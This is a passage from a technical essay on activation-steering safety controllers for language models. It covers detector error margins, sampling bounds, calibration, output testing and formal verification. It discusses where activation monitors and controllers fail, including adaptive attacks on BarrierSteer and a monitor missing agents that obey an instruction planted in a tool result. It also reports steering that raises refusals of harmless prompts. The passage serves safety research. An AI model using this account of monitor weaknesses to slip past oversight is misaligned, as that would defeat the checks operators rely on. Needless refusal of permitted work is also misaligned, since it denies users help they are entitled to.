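where 95% of the desired examples lie within the distance ε. The solution comes from a quadratic equation. If no α satisfies the condition, the method uses the one that brings the activation closest.

Vogels and colleagues compared four steering methods across six models and seven datasets. Their own method produced coherent text and had the best average rank, 1.67 against 1.93 for the runner-up, though two of the other methods ranked higher on the refusal dataset. Keeping activations near natural ones therefore seems to help with steering in general, but these results don't measure r for a safety controller.

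The method doesn't fix the bound either. It always takes the largest permitted α, so activations that can reach the permitted region land exactly on its surface, where natural activations almost never lie. So d is still 1, even though the moved states now have natural neighbours on both sides. The distance also doesn't measure the directions that the compression discarded, and a state could be highly unusual in those.

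An operator could instead collect moved states, let the model continue from them, have a judge label the continuations, and add the states with those labels to the detector's training data. This would give the detector its first examples from the region where the controller puts activations. Retraining would also shift the boundary, and the controller would then move activations to the new boundary, where there are no examples yet. Experiments would have to show whether the boundary stops shifting after repeated rounds, and each round would need a fresh test of what the model writes from the newly moved states.

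## Can a safety margin absorb the detector's error?

A controller for a language model can allow for the detector's error by keeping the detector's score inside its limit by a safety margin. If the margin is larger than the detector's worst error, a proof about the learned region also holds for the intended one, but it is hard to find out how large the worst error is.

### A margin larger than the worst error

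Let B be the learned boundary function and B* the true one, which is non-negative exactly on the intended safe region. Suppose that the two never differ by more than η, and that the controller keeps B(x) at or above a margin m. Then

B*(x) ≥ B(x) − η

≥ m − η

If the margin m is larger than the detector's maximum error η, the state is inside the intended region. For example, a margin of 0.10 and an error of at most 0.04 leave a clearance of at least 0.06.

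Suppose an operator accepts a 20% chance of harm, so that B*(x) = 0.20 − q(x), and the detector estimates the risk q(x) to within 4 percentage points. If the controller keeps the estimate at or below 10%, the real risk is at most 14%. If the operator accepts only a 1% risk, the margin can't exceed 0.01, so the detector would have to estimate the risk to within one percentage point at every state.

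The detector's errors can break the guarantee only when they make a state look safer than it is and the model continues from that state. The model also continues from the moved states, and a single such error larger than the margin is enough to break the proof.

A margin also can't separate two states that have the same score. In the two-dimensional picture, the calm poisoning instructions, at (2, 0.5), and the average harmless text, at (1, 1), both score 3, which is 1 below the probe's limit of 4. Any margin that excludes the instructions therefore also excludes the average harmless text.

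### A smooth copy of the classifier

Singh and colleagues, whose controller keeps a fixed margin in an idealised transformer, apply this argument to the error from approximating their toxicity classifier. Where the classifier isn't smooth enough for their theorem, they propose running the controller on a smooth surrogate. If the surrogate and the original classifier differ by at most η everywhere in the state space, and the controller keeps a margin m on the surrogate, the original classifier keeps a margin of m − η. With their toxicity threshold of 0.5, a margin of 0.1 and an error of 0.04, the original score cannot exceed 0.44 while the theorem's other conditions hold.

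Bounding this error is a realistic goal because both functions are computer programs. Many classifiers use the function max(0, x), which has a kink at zero, and a common smooth replacement is ln(1 + e^(kx))/k. The two differ most at x = 0, by ln(2)/k, or 0.07 when k = 10. Tracing such differences through the later layers gives a bound on the whole network's error, though it may be loose.

The argument doesn't cover the difference between the original classifier's scores and real harm. If that difference can reach η₂, the margin has to exceed η + η₂, and η₂ may be large. Suppose the classifier gives a polite threat a toxicity of 0.02, while careful human judges would give it 0.9. Then η₂ is at least 0.88, and a margin that large doesn't fit under a threshold of 0.5.

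In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a margin absorbed a different kind of error, caused by an adversary disturbing the controller's corrections. They ran 40 trials at each strength of disturbance. At a strength of 0.10, the trajectory crossed the toxicity threshold in 18% of trials, compared with 55% for an earlier method without a margin. At 0.20, the figures were 65% and 78%. The margin helped much less against the larger disturbance, and the detector's error could likewise exceed its margin.

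### A small average error can hide a large one

Detectors usually come with an average measure of performance, such as accuracy on held-out examples. A detector that is right on 99% of examples may be completely wrong on the other 1%, so its accuracy puts no useful limit on η. A larger test can still miss rare large errors. If the error exceeds the margin on one state in 10,000, a test on 1,000 states has about a 90% chance of including none of those states.

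In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a neural network on 1,000 values of a wavy function with a single input. The network's average error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, nearly 70 times as high. A safety margin of 0.10 would be far larger than the average error but too small to cover the largest.

They also prove the problem gets much worse with more inputs. Suppose the function to be learned is a neural network with 15 inputs, seven layers and weights of at most 2. To guarantee an error below about 0.001 at every point, any learning method would need more samples than there are atoms in the universe, even if it could choose where to sample. The number of samples needed for a small average error grows far more slowly with the number of inputs.

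The theorem concerns learning every network of a given size, and the true harm function could be simpler than the hardest of them. Berner and colleagues note that some simpler classes, such as polynomials with few terms, need only a manageable number of samples. If B* were exactly linear in an activation with 4,096 coordinates, 4,097 well-chosen exact values would determine it everywhere. But nobody has shown that harm is exactly linear, and a label from one response is a noisy sample of the risk.

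### From samples to a bound at every state

There is a standard way to get a worst-case bound from samples, which combines dense sampling with a limit on how fast the functions can change. A function has a *Lipschitz constant* L if its values at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points. Let L be the constant for B and L* the constant for B*. Suppose that every state lies within a distance ρ of some labelled sample, and that the detector's error at each sample is at most e₀. On the way from the nearest sample to a new state, B can change by at most Lρ and B* by at most L*ρ. Therefore

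η ≤ e₀ + (L + L*)ρ

If e₀ = 0.01, both constants are 0.15, and ρ = 0.1, the bound is 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.04, which is the error in the first example.

Roboticists have used this kind of argument to learn barrier functions with proofs. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) surround recorded states in which an expert behaved safely with a layer of samples treated as unsafe, and require the learned function to be at most −γ at each sample. If the samples are closer together than γ/L, where L is the most the function can change per unit of distance, the function has to be negative throughout the layer, so the learned region can't extend past it. In their two-dimensional example γ was 0.3 and the spacing 0.033, so L could be at most about 9. They checked all the theorem's conditions in that example, and used simulation to test a six-dimensional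 one in which two aircraft avoid each other.

Robey and colleagues can avoid estimating L* because they know the true safe set. Their aircraft must stay at least 0.5 units apart, so they can use a formula to check whether a small ball around a demonstrated state is also safe. But for a language model, a harmless response doesn't show that activations near the ones that produced it are also harmless.

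### When the robot misreads its own state

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, treat a problem closer to detector error. Their robot knows its safe set but has to estimate its own position from camera images. If the estimate is never off by more than ε, the controller can enforce a stricter barrier condition:

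dB/dt − ε(L₁ + L₂‖u‖) ≥ −r·B

The controller evaluates B and its rate of change at the estimated state. Here u is the control input, and L₁ and L₂ bound how much an error in the state can affect the condition. The allowance grows with the size of u because a large input is riskier when the robot's position is uncertain.

The test used a simulated Segway that estimated its position and tilt with a model trained on 800 labelled images. The Segway left the safe set under the ordinary barrier controller but stayed inside under the stricter one. The assumed maximum error was 0.2, and the largest error during the successful run was 0.201. This slight breach could be measured because the Segway's true state was available in the simulation, whereas no instrument measures the true risk of an activation.

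Their bound on the error of a learned estimate also allows for noisy labels. It has the form

Lγ + σ/√n

where n is the number of samples within a distance γ of the state and σ reflects the noise. A yes-or-no label has a standard deviation of up to 0.5, so bringing the second term down to 0.01 could take 2,500 labels near every state. Dean and colleagues remark that safety needs bounds at each point, while analyses of machine learning tend to concentrate on the average error.

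*Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) presents a later method that allows for errors in both the robot's sensing and the model of its motion, and tests it on camera images in a driving simulator. The method assumes bounds on both errors are available. For a language model, the corresponding bound is η, which is missing.

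### How fast can the risk change?

The sampling argument also needs a value for L*, the limit on how fast the true function changes. If B* measures risk and the model always picks its most likely token, L* may not exist, because the risk in a fixed context can jump from 0 to 1. Any continuous score must be wrong by at least one half somewhere near such a jump.

Random sampling of tokens smooths these jumps, but the risk could still change very fast. If 12 layers remain and each can at most double a small difference between two activations, the difference could grow 4,096-fold before the model picks a token. If L* were that large, a margin of 0.10 would require samples less than 0.00003 apart. The real rate is probably much lower, since Robey and colleagues note that multiplying the limits for separate layers gives a loose bound. Computing the exact constant of a neural network is generally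 intractable.

Alternatively, B* could be the distance to the edge of the intended region, counted as negative outside it. This function changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, whatever the model does. But the labels would then have to be distances. Confirming that a harmless state is at least 0.1 from the edge would require ruling out harm throughout a ball of radius 0.1 around it, which is the original problem.

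### Covering 4,096 dimensions

Even with a good limit on both rates, the number of samples is forbidding. Suppose that activations fill a ball of radius R in d dimensions, and that every point must lie within R/2 of a sample. Each sample accounts for a ball of half the radius, which has 1/2ᵈ of the volume, so the number of samples is at least

2ᵈ

For d = 4,096 this is about 10¹²³³.

A spacing of half the radius is also far too coarse. With a margin of 0.10, it works only if L + L* is less than 0.2/R. If the two functions change equally fast, neither can then vary by more than 0.2 across the ball. For a risk that rises steadily from 0 to 1 across the ball, the nearest sample must be less than a tenth of the radius away, which takes at least 10⁴⁰⁹⁶ samples.

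Tran and colleagues trained BarrierSteer on about 2.75 million labelled activations per model. By the same volume argument, smaller balls centred on that many samples could cover a ball in at most 21 dimensions if they had half its radius, and in at most six if they had a tenth of it. Robey and colleagues work with two and six dimensions, where dense sampling is feasible.

### Do natural activations fill fewer dimensions?

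Robey and colleagues respond to the exponential sample requirement by arguing that expert demonstrations occupy only a small part of the state space, so the samples need to cover only that part. The same is surely true of language model activations to some extent. In Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiment, Llama's activations over 200 prompts varied appreciably in only about 60 dimensions. Covering a direction in which activations hardly vary takes almost no extra samples.

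Sixty dimensions are still too many for this method. Covering a 60-dimensional ball so that every point is within half the ball's radius of a sample takes at least 10¹⁸ samples, several hundred billion times as many as BarrierSteer had. Natural activations may need far fewer, because they could form clusters or thin curved sheets that fill little of the ball. Counting the directions in which they vary isn't enough to determine how many samples would cover them.

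Moved states weaken the reply even if natural activations turn out to be easy to cover. A correction along one fixed direction adds at most one dimension to the set, so the number of dimensions isn't the main difficulty. The bound depends on the distance to the nearest labelled sample, and the controller can increase that distance. With the constants from the first example, a moved state 5 units from the nearest sample could have an error of

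0.01 + 0.30 × 5 = 1.51

which is 15 times the margin. The risk may also change faster there. Finlayson and colleagues found areas between natural activations where the later layers push nearby points apart, and a correction may end in one of them.

### A theorem that assumes an exact probe

Recent theory on steering robots leaves the same gap. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It proves that, in an idealised version of such a network, moving the internal representation further along a certain direction never lowers the expected value of a chosen physical quantity, such as the height of a mug. But the theorem assumes a linear probe that predicts exactly how every possible sequence of movements will affect that quantity.

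They justify the assumption with another theorem, which shows that a suitable representation with enough dimensions can make the worst error as small as desired. That representation comes from the robot's equations of motion, and a trained network is not guaranteed to have it. Jeong and colleagues leave the effect of a finite probe error on steering to future work.

Steering can still work well with an imperfect probe. In a pretrained robot model, a direction computed from the probe and the network's action layers moved the target quantity steadily in the right direction in 138 of 140 tests. The simulator measured each object's position directly, so the two failures were easy to find.

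### What caution costs

Without a proven η, an operator could choose a large margin and hope it is enough, but this would cause unnecessary corrections. The best available evidence on the downsides of caution comes from Tran and colleagues, who varied BarrierSteer's steering strength on Qwen2-1.5B. The table gives percentages averaged over repeated runs.

| Steering strength | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU accuracy |
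|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 56.8 | 28.0 | 55.7 |
| 0.01 | 24.8 | 29.4 | 55.7 |
| 0.1 | 12.7 | 60.1 | 50.2 |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 76.9 | 37.8 |

The first increase in strength more than halves the success rate of adaptive attacks and hardly affects ordinary use. The next one doubles the refusals. Standard attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time even at the lowest strength, so raising it helps almost only against attackers who adapt to the defence.

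The side effects vary widely between models. Over the same range, refusals rose from 42% to 49% on Llama-2-7B. On Ministral-8B they rose from 16% to 58%, and accuracy on a school mathematics test fell from 65% to 6%. On Gemma-2-9B refusals barely changed, but the adaptive attack was as successful at full strength as at the lowest strength.

Steering strength differs from a margin because it only changes how hard the controller pushes once a state is outside the region. A margin moves the boundary inwards, so the controller also corrects states it would otherwise have left alone. BarrierSteer has a separate setting for the margin, a threshold that every barrier score must reach, and Tran and colleagues set it to zero. Their training loss also contains a margin, but it only pushes the scores of known unsafe examples further below zero and doesn't limit the error at other states.

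Testers could measure the effects of a real margin by raising the threshold in steps while holding the strength fixed. At each step, they would count the harmful outputs that remain and the harmless requests that the model refuses. An operator could choose a sensible margin from the results, but the evidence for its safety would come from the tested outputs, because the proof would still lack a value for η.

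## Can calibration or formal proof tie the region to what the model outputs?

A worst-case margin needs a bound on the detector's error at every state, and nobody has one for a language model. Statistical methods can bound the average error on inputs like those in a test, which is a weaker guarantee but much easier to get. An operator can apply these methods to the detector or, better, to the text that the steered model writes. Formal proof can cover infinitely many inputs, but it has so far relied on another learned model to connect them with meaning.

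### Setting a threshold on fresh data

*Conformal calibration* sets a detector's threshold using labelled examples that were not used to train it. Suppose an operator has 99 harmful examples and wants the region to admit at most 5% of harmful states. The operator sorts the examples' scores and sets the threshold just below the fifth lowest. A new harmful state from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It enters the region only if it ranks among the lowest five, so its chance of entering is 5%.

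This argument works for any detector, however bad. A bad detector simply gets a very low limit, which excludes most harmless states too.

The argument assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the old and new examples is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this, but a new attack or a new version of the model can break it. The 5% is also an average, so the detector could miss half the cases of a rare kind of harm and still meet it.

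Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, used calibrated probes to predict from the end of a prompt what the model would do next, such as whether it would refuse. The probe makes a prediction only when its confidence is above a threshold, and they chose the lowest threshold at which it was right at least 90% of the time on validation data. Their rule omits the textbook correction for sample size, so the textbook guarantee doesn't apply. On a collection of malicious and harmless prompts, the probe still made predictions for 83% of them and was right more than 90% of the time. Its accuracy fell as low as 84% when it predicted whether the model would break a required JSON format.

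### Testing the output directly

Calibration on natural activations limits how many harmful states the detector misses, but not r, the share of moved states that still lead to harm, because moved states aren't exchangeable with natural ones. An operator can avoid this problem by running the steered model on fresh prompts and having a judge label the text it generates.

If a share p of outputs is harmful, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

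p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 trials produce no harmful output, the upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs is about 0.1%. This bound covers harm from states the detector missed, from failed corrections, and from harmless answers that the correction made harmful, so the operator doesn't have to separate these causes.

Even when the model fails the test, the result gives an upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs. In the invented model with r = 0.1, 0.87% of outputs are harmful, so a tester would expect about 26 in 3,000. Finding 26 gives an upper bound of about 1.2%, compared with 6.9% for the bound that used the distance between moved and natural states.

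The arithmetic is simple, but its conditions are hard to meet:

- The trials must be independent. Tran and colleagues held out 80 HarmBench requests to test BarrierSteer. If each request counts as one trial, however many attacks disguise it, a perfect result gives a bound of only 3.7%.
- The operator must not choose the settings on the same test. With 20 settings to choose from, keeping the 95% confidence for all of them takes about 6,000 clean trials per setting.
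- The judge must recognise the harm. If it catches 80% of harmful outputs, the 0.1% becomes 0.125%, but a kind of harm that it never recognises has no bound at all.
- The prompts must resemble those in use, which rules out attackers who look for prompts that the test didn't include.

Severe harms also need far more trials. A bound of one in a million takes three million clean outputs.

### What does the region still add?

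The region and its controller may be why the model passes the test, but the bound would be the same whatever the reason. If an ordinary output filter also passed 3,000 trials, the operator would have the same evidence for it, without a theorem or a probe.

A region helps the operator decide which outputs to test. Steering the invented model reduces harm only if r, the share of moved states that lead to harmful text, is below 27%. If the operator tests ten randomly chosen moved states and all lead to harmless text, the 95% upper bound on r is 26%, just below that threshold. A tester who didn't know which activations the controller had moved would need to test about 150 outputs to include ten from moved states.

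The detector can also show that a test is out of date. If the controller moved 6.7% of activations during the test and moves 15% a month later, the inputs have changed and the operator should test again. A steady share is only weak evidence that the test still applies, because a new kind of harm that the detector scores as safe would leave the share unchanged.

### How far can an evaluation of a monitor go?

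These uses depend on a detector that keeps its calibrated error rates on new inputs. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, distinguishes three claims that an evaluation of an activation monitor might support:

- the activations contain information about the target, which a good ranking of held-out examples can show;
- the activations improve on a specified monitor that reads only what is visible at the same moment;
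- an alarm with a fixed threshold works, which requires independent calibration data, acceptable error rates on a separate test and enough harmful cases.

Gao examined four settings, and none supported the third claim. In one, a Qwen2.5-7B agent read a tool result containing a planted instruction, and the monitor predicted whether the agent would obey it. One version of the monitor had an AUC of 0.92, but with its threshold set for at most 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts.

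The main version of the monitor showed how exchangeability can fail. Gao calibrated its threshold on 100 independent cases to keep false alarms to at most 10%. In the test, the monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a result this bad would have been about 0.2%. The model, code and threshold were frozen, but the calibration and test sets used different user tasks.

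In another setting, with a web-browsing agent, the probe's AUC was 0.87, but Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration. By the formula from the output test, even the loosest usable threshold needs 59 cases for a 5% false-alarm limit and 29 for a 10% limit. Gao therefore set no threshold and treated the resulting absence of false alarms as an abstention rather than a success.

The results for the other two settings were better. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms, adding activations to a text-based monitor raised detection from 38% to 64% for high-stakes prompts and from 61% to 72% for future refusals. So activations can help a monitor even when the evidence doesn't support a calibrated alarm. None of the three claims covers steering, because Gao treats whether an intervention helps as a separate question.

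### Calibrating the decision to steer

Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, calibrate a rule that decides when to intervene. They steer a robot model by rewriting its instructions, not by changing its activations. Rewriting sometimes makes the robot worse at its task, so a second model predicts how much a rewrite will help, and the robot follows the original instruction when the prediction falls below a threshold. They collect cases in which rewriting did harm and set the threshold so that only about 10% of those cases would pass.

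In simulation, the uncalibrated rule allowed 39% of the harmful rewrites and the calibrated rule allowed 9%. On a real robot arm, calibration reduced the share from 61% to 2%. The average success rate in simulation was 71% with unrestricted rewriting and 76% with the calibrated rule, so declining to steer did not lower the average.

Calibrating on labels that record what the intervention did is closer to what a safety controller needs than calibrating a detector of harmful states. An operator could run flagged prompts with and without the correction, have a judge compare the answers, and learn when the correction helps. When it doesn't help, the controller could refuse the prompt, since leaving the activation alone might let a harmful answer through.

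Such labels take a lot of work to collect, though. For the robot, they required repeated runs of the same task with and without rewriting, and success was easy to check. The guarantee also covers only changes in scene and wording like those in the calibration data, as Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy acknowledge.

### Hazards that the state doesn't contain

Calibration can set a sensible threshold, but it can't supply information that the activations lack. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies this in robots that plan using a *latent world model*, a network that compresses camera images into an internal state and predicts how actions will change that state. A classifier on this state defines the safe region.

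In one task, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. An ordinary camera shows temperature only indirectly, for example when some of the wax has visibly melted. The controller that used only this camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. The controller that also used an infrared camera lifted the pan every time.

Kim and colleagues estimated that images from the ordinary camera removed only 22% of the uncertainty about whether the label was safe or overheated, compared with 80% for infrared images. A linear probe on the encoded ordinary images still classified 87% of them correctly. That accuracy was misleading because most of the images were labeled safe, so a probe could score well while missing many of the overheated ones.

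In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could record a spill but couldn't show beforehand whether one was coming. The camera-only model had put the risk below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill.

Kim and colleagues then calibrated the threshold on 50 spills, aiming to let through about 12% of dangerous movements. With a full bottle, the robot spilled rice in 14% of trials, whether it had only a camera or a touch sensor as well. Calibration had made the two setups about equally safe, but the robot with only a camera had less information and refused more harmless movements. With an empty bottle, it poured in 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the robot that also had touch.

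They also found a partial remedy for the wax task. They trained a model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones, then ran it with the ordinary camera alone. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials, even though its encoded images contained no more information about overheating than before. The model had learned that lifting the pan helps, but it still couldn't detect when lifting was necessary, so it often lifted the pan too early.

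A language model's activations can also lack the information needed to tell harmful cases from harmless ones. If two people type the same question about a poison, one to protect a child and the other to hurt somebody, the activations are identical, so no region can separate the two cases. Missing knowledge causes the same problem. Ashok and May found that their probes failed to predict whether the model would answer multiple-choice questions incorrectly, which they attribute to the need for knowledge outside the model. A calibrated region can limit such harms only by excluding many harmless states along with the harmful ones.

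### From verified vectors to sentences

Formal verification proves that a network gives the same answer everywhere in a region, without relying on sampling. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, studied this for small classifiers that screen a chatbot's input. One recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a vector, called an embedding. A verifier then tries to prove that every vector in a box around the embedding gets the same label.

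A verified box contains infinitely many vectors, but hardly any of them are embeddings of real sentences. It may also contain embeddings of sentences with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between a region and the sentences it is meant to represent the *embedding gap*. They measured it by generating variants of the original sentences, with typos, altered words or new phrasing, and counting how many fell inside the boxes. The table gives the percentages for an ordinary classifier, first for robot questions and then for medical questions.

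| Region around each sentence | Regions verified | Variants inside any region |
|---|---|---|
| Very small cube | 88.7 / 97.9 | 1.95 / 0.09 |
| Cube ten times as wide | 0 / 5.0 | 38.5 / 28.5 |
| Box enclosing some variants of the sentence | 1.8 / 50.1 | 47.7 / 28.7 |

Almost all the small cubes are verified, but they are almost useless because they contain so few of the variants. For the medical questions, they contained ten of 11,209. Someone who saw only the 97.9% verification rate would wrongly think the classifier was nearly proven safe.

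Boxes built from variants of each sentence gave a better compromise. Casadio and colleagues used training designed for these boxes, a more exact verifier and a filter for bad variants. They verified 73% of the medical boxes, and the verified boxes contained 71% of the variants. For robot questions, both figures were 22%. The coverage figures are somewhat inflated because the same rewording methods produced both the boxes and the test sentences.

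At worst, 3 of 3,400 boxes contained a sentence with the wrong meaning, and none of the 989 medical boxes did. One such sentence was a variant of "Are you a chump?", which the classifier provably treats as a question about being a robot. The test sentences were also imperfect. When two people checked a language model's rewordings of sentences from the robot dataset, they judged that only 78% and 70% had kept the original label.

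The proof establishes the classifier's answer for every point in a box, but finding out which sentences fall inside the box requires testing. The gap between the proof and the text is wider for a controller, because it may move activations to states that no prompt produces, and the text of interest is generated afterwards. A proof about that text would have to cover all the later layers and the choice of tokens. By comparison, the basic classifier in these experiments had 30 inputs and two layers.

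### Taking concepts from a second model

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, try to verify properties stated in terms of human-understandable concepts. They use CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to analyze an image classifier. A typical property is that whenever the classifier predicts "truck", the image shows wheels more strongly than ears.

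One method defines a concept such as "wheels" by averaging CLIP's vectors for several captions about it. It then fits a linear map, plus a constant, from the image classifier's internal vectors to CLIP's. The strength of the concept in an image is the cosine between the mapped vector and the averaged caption vector. Because the classifier's last stage is also linear, checking a property over a box of internal vectors becomes a linear programming problem that takes a few seconds to solve.

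This method needs no hand-labelled examples of each concept, but the proof depends on CLIP and on the map. The map explained 79% of the variance in CLIP's vectors on test images. In one example, CLIP correctly classified a picture as a plane, but the classifier's vector for the same picture was labelled "ship" once mapped into CLIP's space. Mangal and colleagues state that their verification is sound only for the meaning this construction gives each concept. A perfect map would have to agree with CLIP on every image, much as LiSeCo's lemma requires the probe to agree with the toxicity scorer at every activation.

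Verification also requires choosing which vectors to check. Proofs over all possible inputs usually fail because of meaningless images, and nobody has an exact description of the realistic ones. The proof therefore covers only boxes around the vectors of known images, which may include unrealistic vectors and leave out realistic ones.

*Generate and Verify* (2020) starts from the meaning instead. A learned decoder draws an image from a few meaningful quantities, such as an object's position, and a perception network estimates those quantities from the image. A verifier joins the two networks and tries to prove that

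|estimate(decoder(s)) − s| ≤ error limit

for every s in a chosen range. Every counterexample then has a readable meaning, such as a particular position at which the estimate is wrong. But the guarantee covers only images that the decoder can draw. If it never draws fog, the proof is silent about fog, and if it draws an object in the wrong place, the supposed true answer is wrong.

For language, such a decoder would have to turn a description of a harmful request into every way people might phrase it. Nobody has built one, and checking that it left nothing out would be as hard as listing the harms. Both methods link a formal property to a concept, provided that one trusts the second model's representation of that concept.

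### Erasing a concept for every linear detector

All the regions so far depend on a particular detector. *LEACE* (2023) proves a theorem that holds for every linear detector. LEACE changes the activations so that no linear detector can predict the label better than a constant guess, as measured by cross-entropy or any other convex loss. This holds exactly when all the labelled groups have the same average activation. LEACE makes the smallest average squared change of any linear correction (with a constant term) that achieves this.

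For two groups, let δ be the difference between their averages, μ the overall average and w the inverse covariance matrix times δ. The erased activation is

x′ = x − δ × w·(x − μ)/(w·δ)

LEACE measures along the probe's direction, w, and moves along the steering direction, δ. In the two-dimensional picture, δ is (2, 1) and w points along (1, 2), if the examples scatter within each group as they did in the earlier calculation. If the groups are equally large, μ is (2, 1.5), and LEACE moves both the toxic average (3, 2) and the harmless average (1, 1) to that point.

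With the theorem, the operator doesn't have to worry about having chosen the wrong linear probe, but only on the distribution that supplied the labels. If the toxic average is (4, 2) instead when the model is in use, the same formula moves it to (2.5, 1.25) and still moves the harmless average to (2, 1.5), so a linear detector can tell them apart again. In practice, the operator also has only a sample of the distribution that supplied the labels.

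Nonlinear detectors can succeed even on the original distribution. Suppose that after erasure the toxic states lie at (0, 2.5) and (4, 0.5) in equal numbers, and the harmless ones all lie at (2, 1.5). The two groups have the same average, but a curved boundary separates them perfectly. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they could also separate the groups.

Erasing a concept also does not necessarily make the output safe. After erasure, every state in the example has a probe score of 5, on the toxic side of the original limit of 4. A model that can no longer distinguish toxic text from harmless text may write toxic text less often, or it may lose the information it needs to avoid writing it, and only a test of the output can show which has happened.
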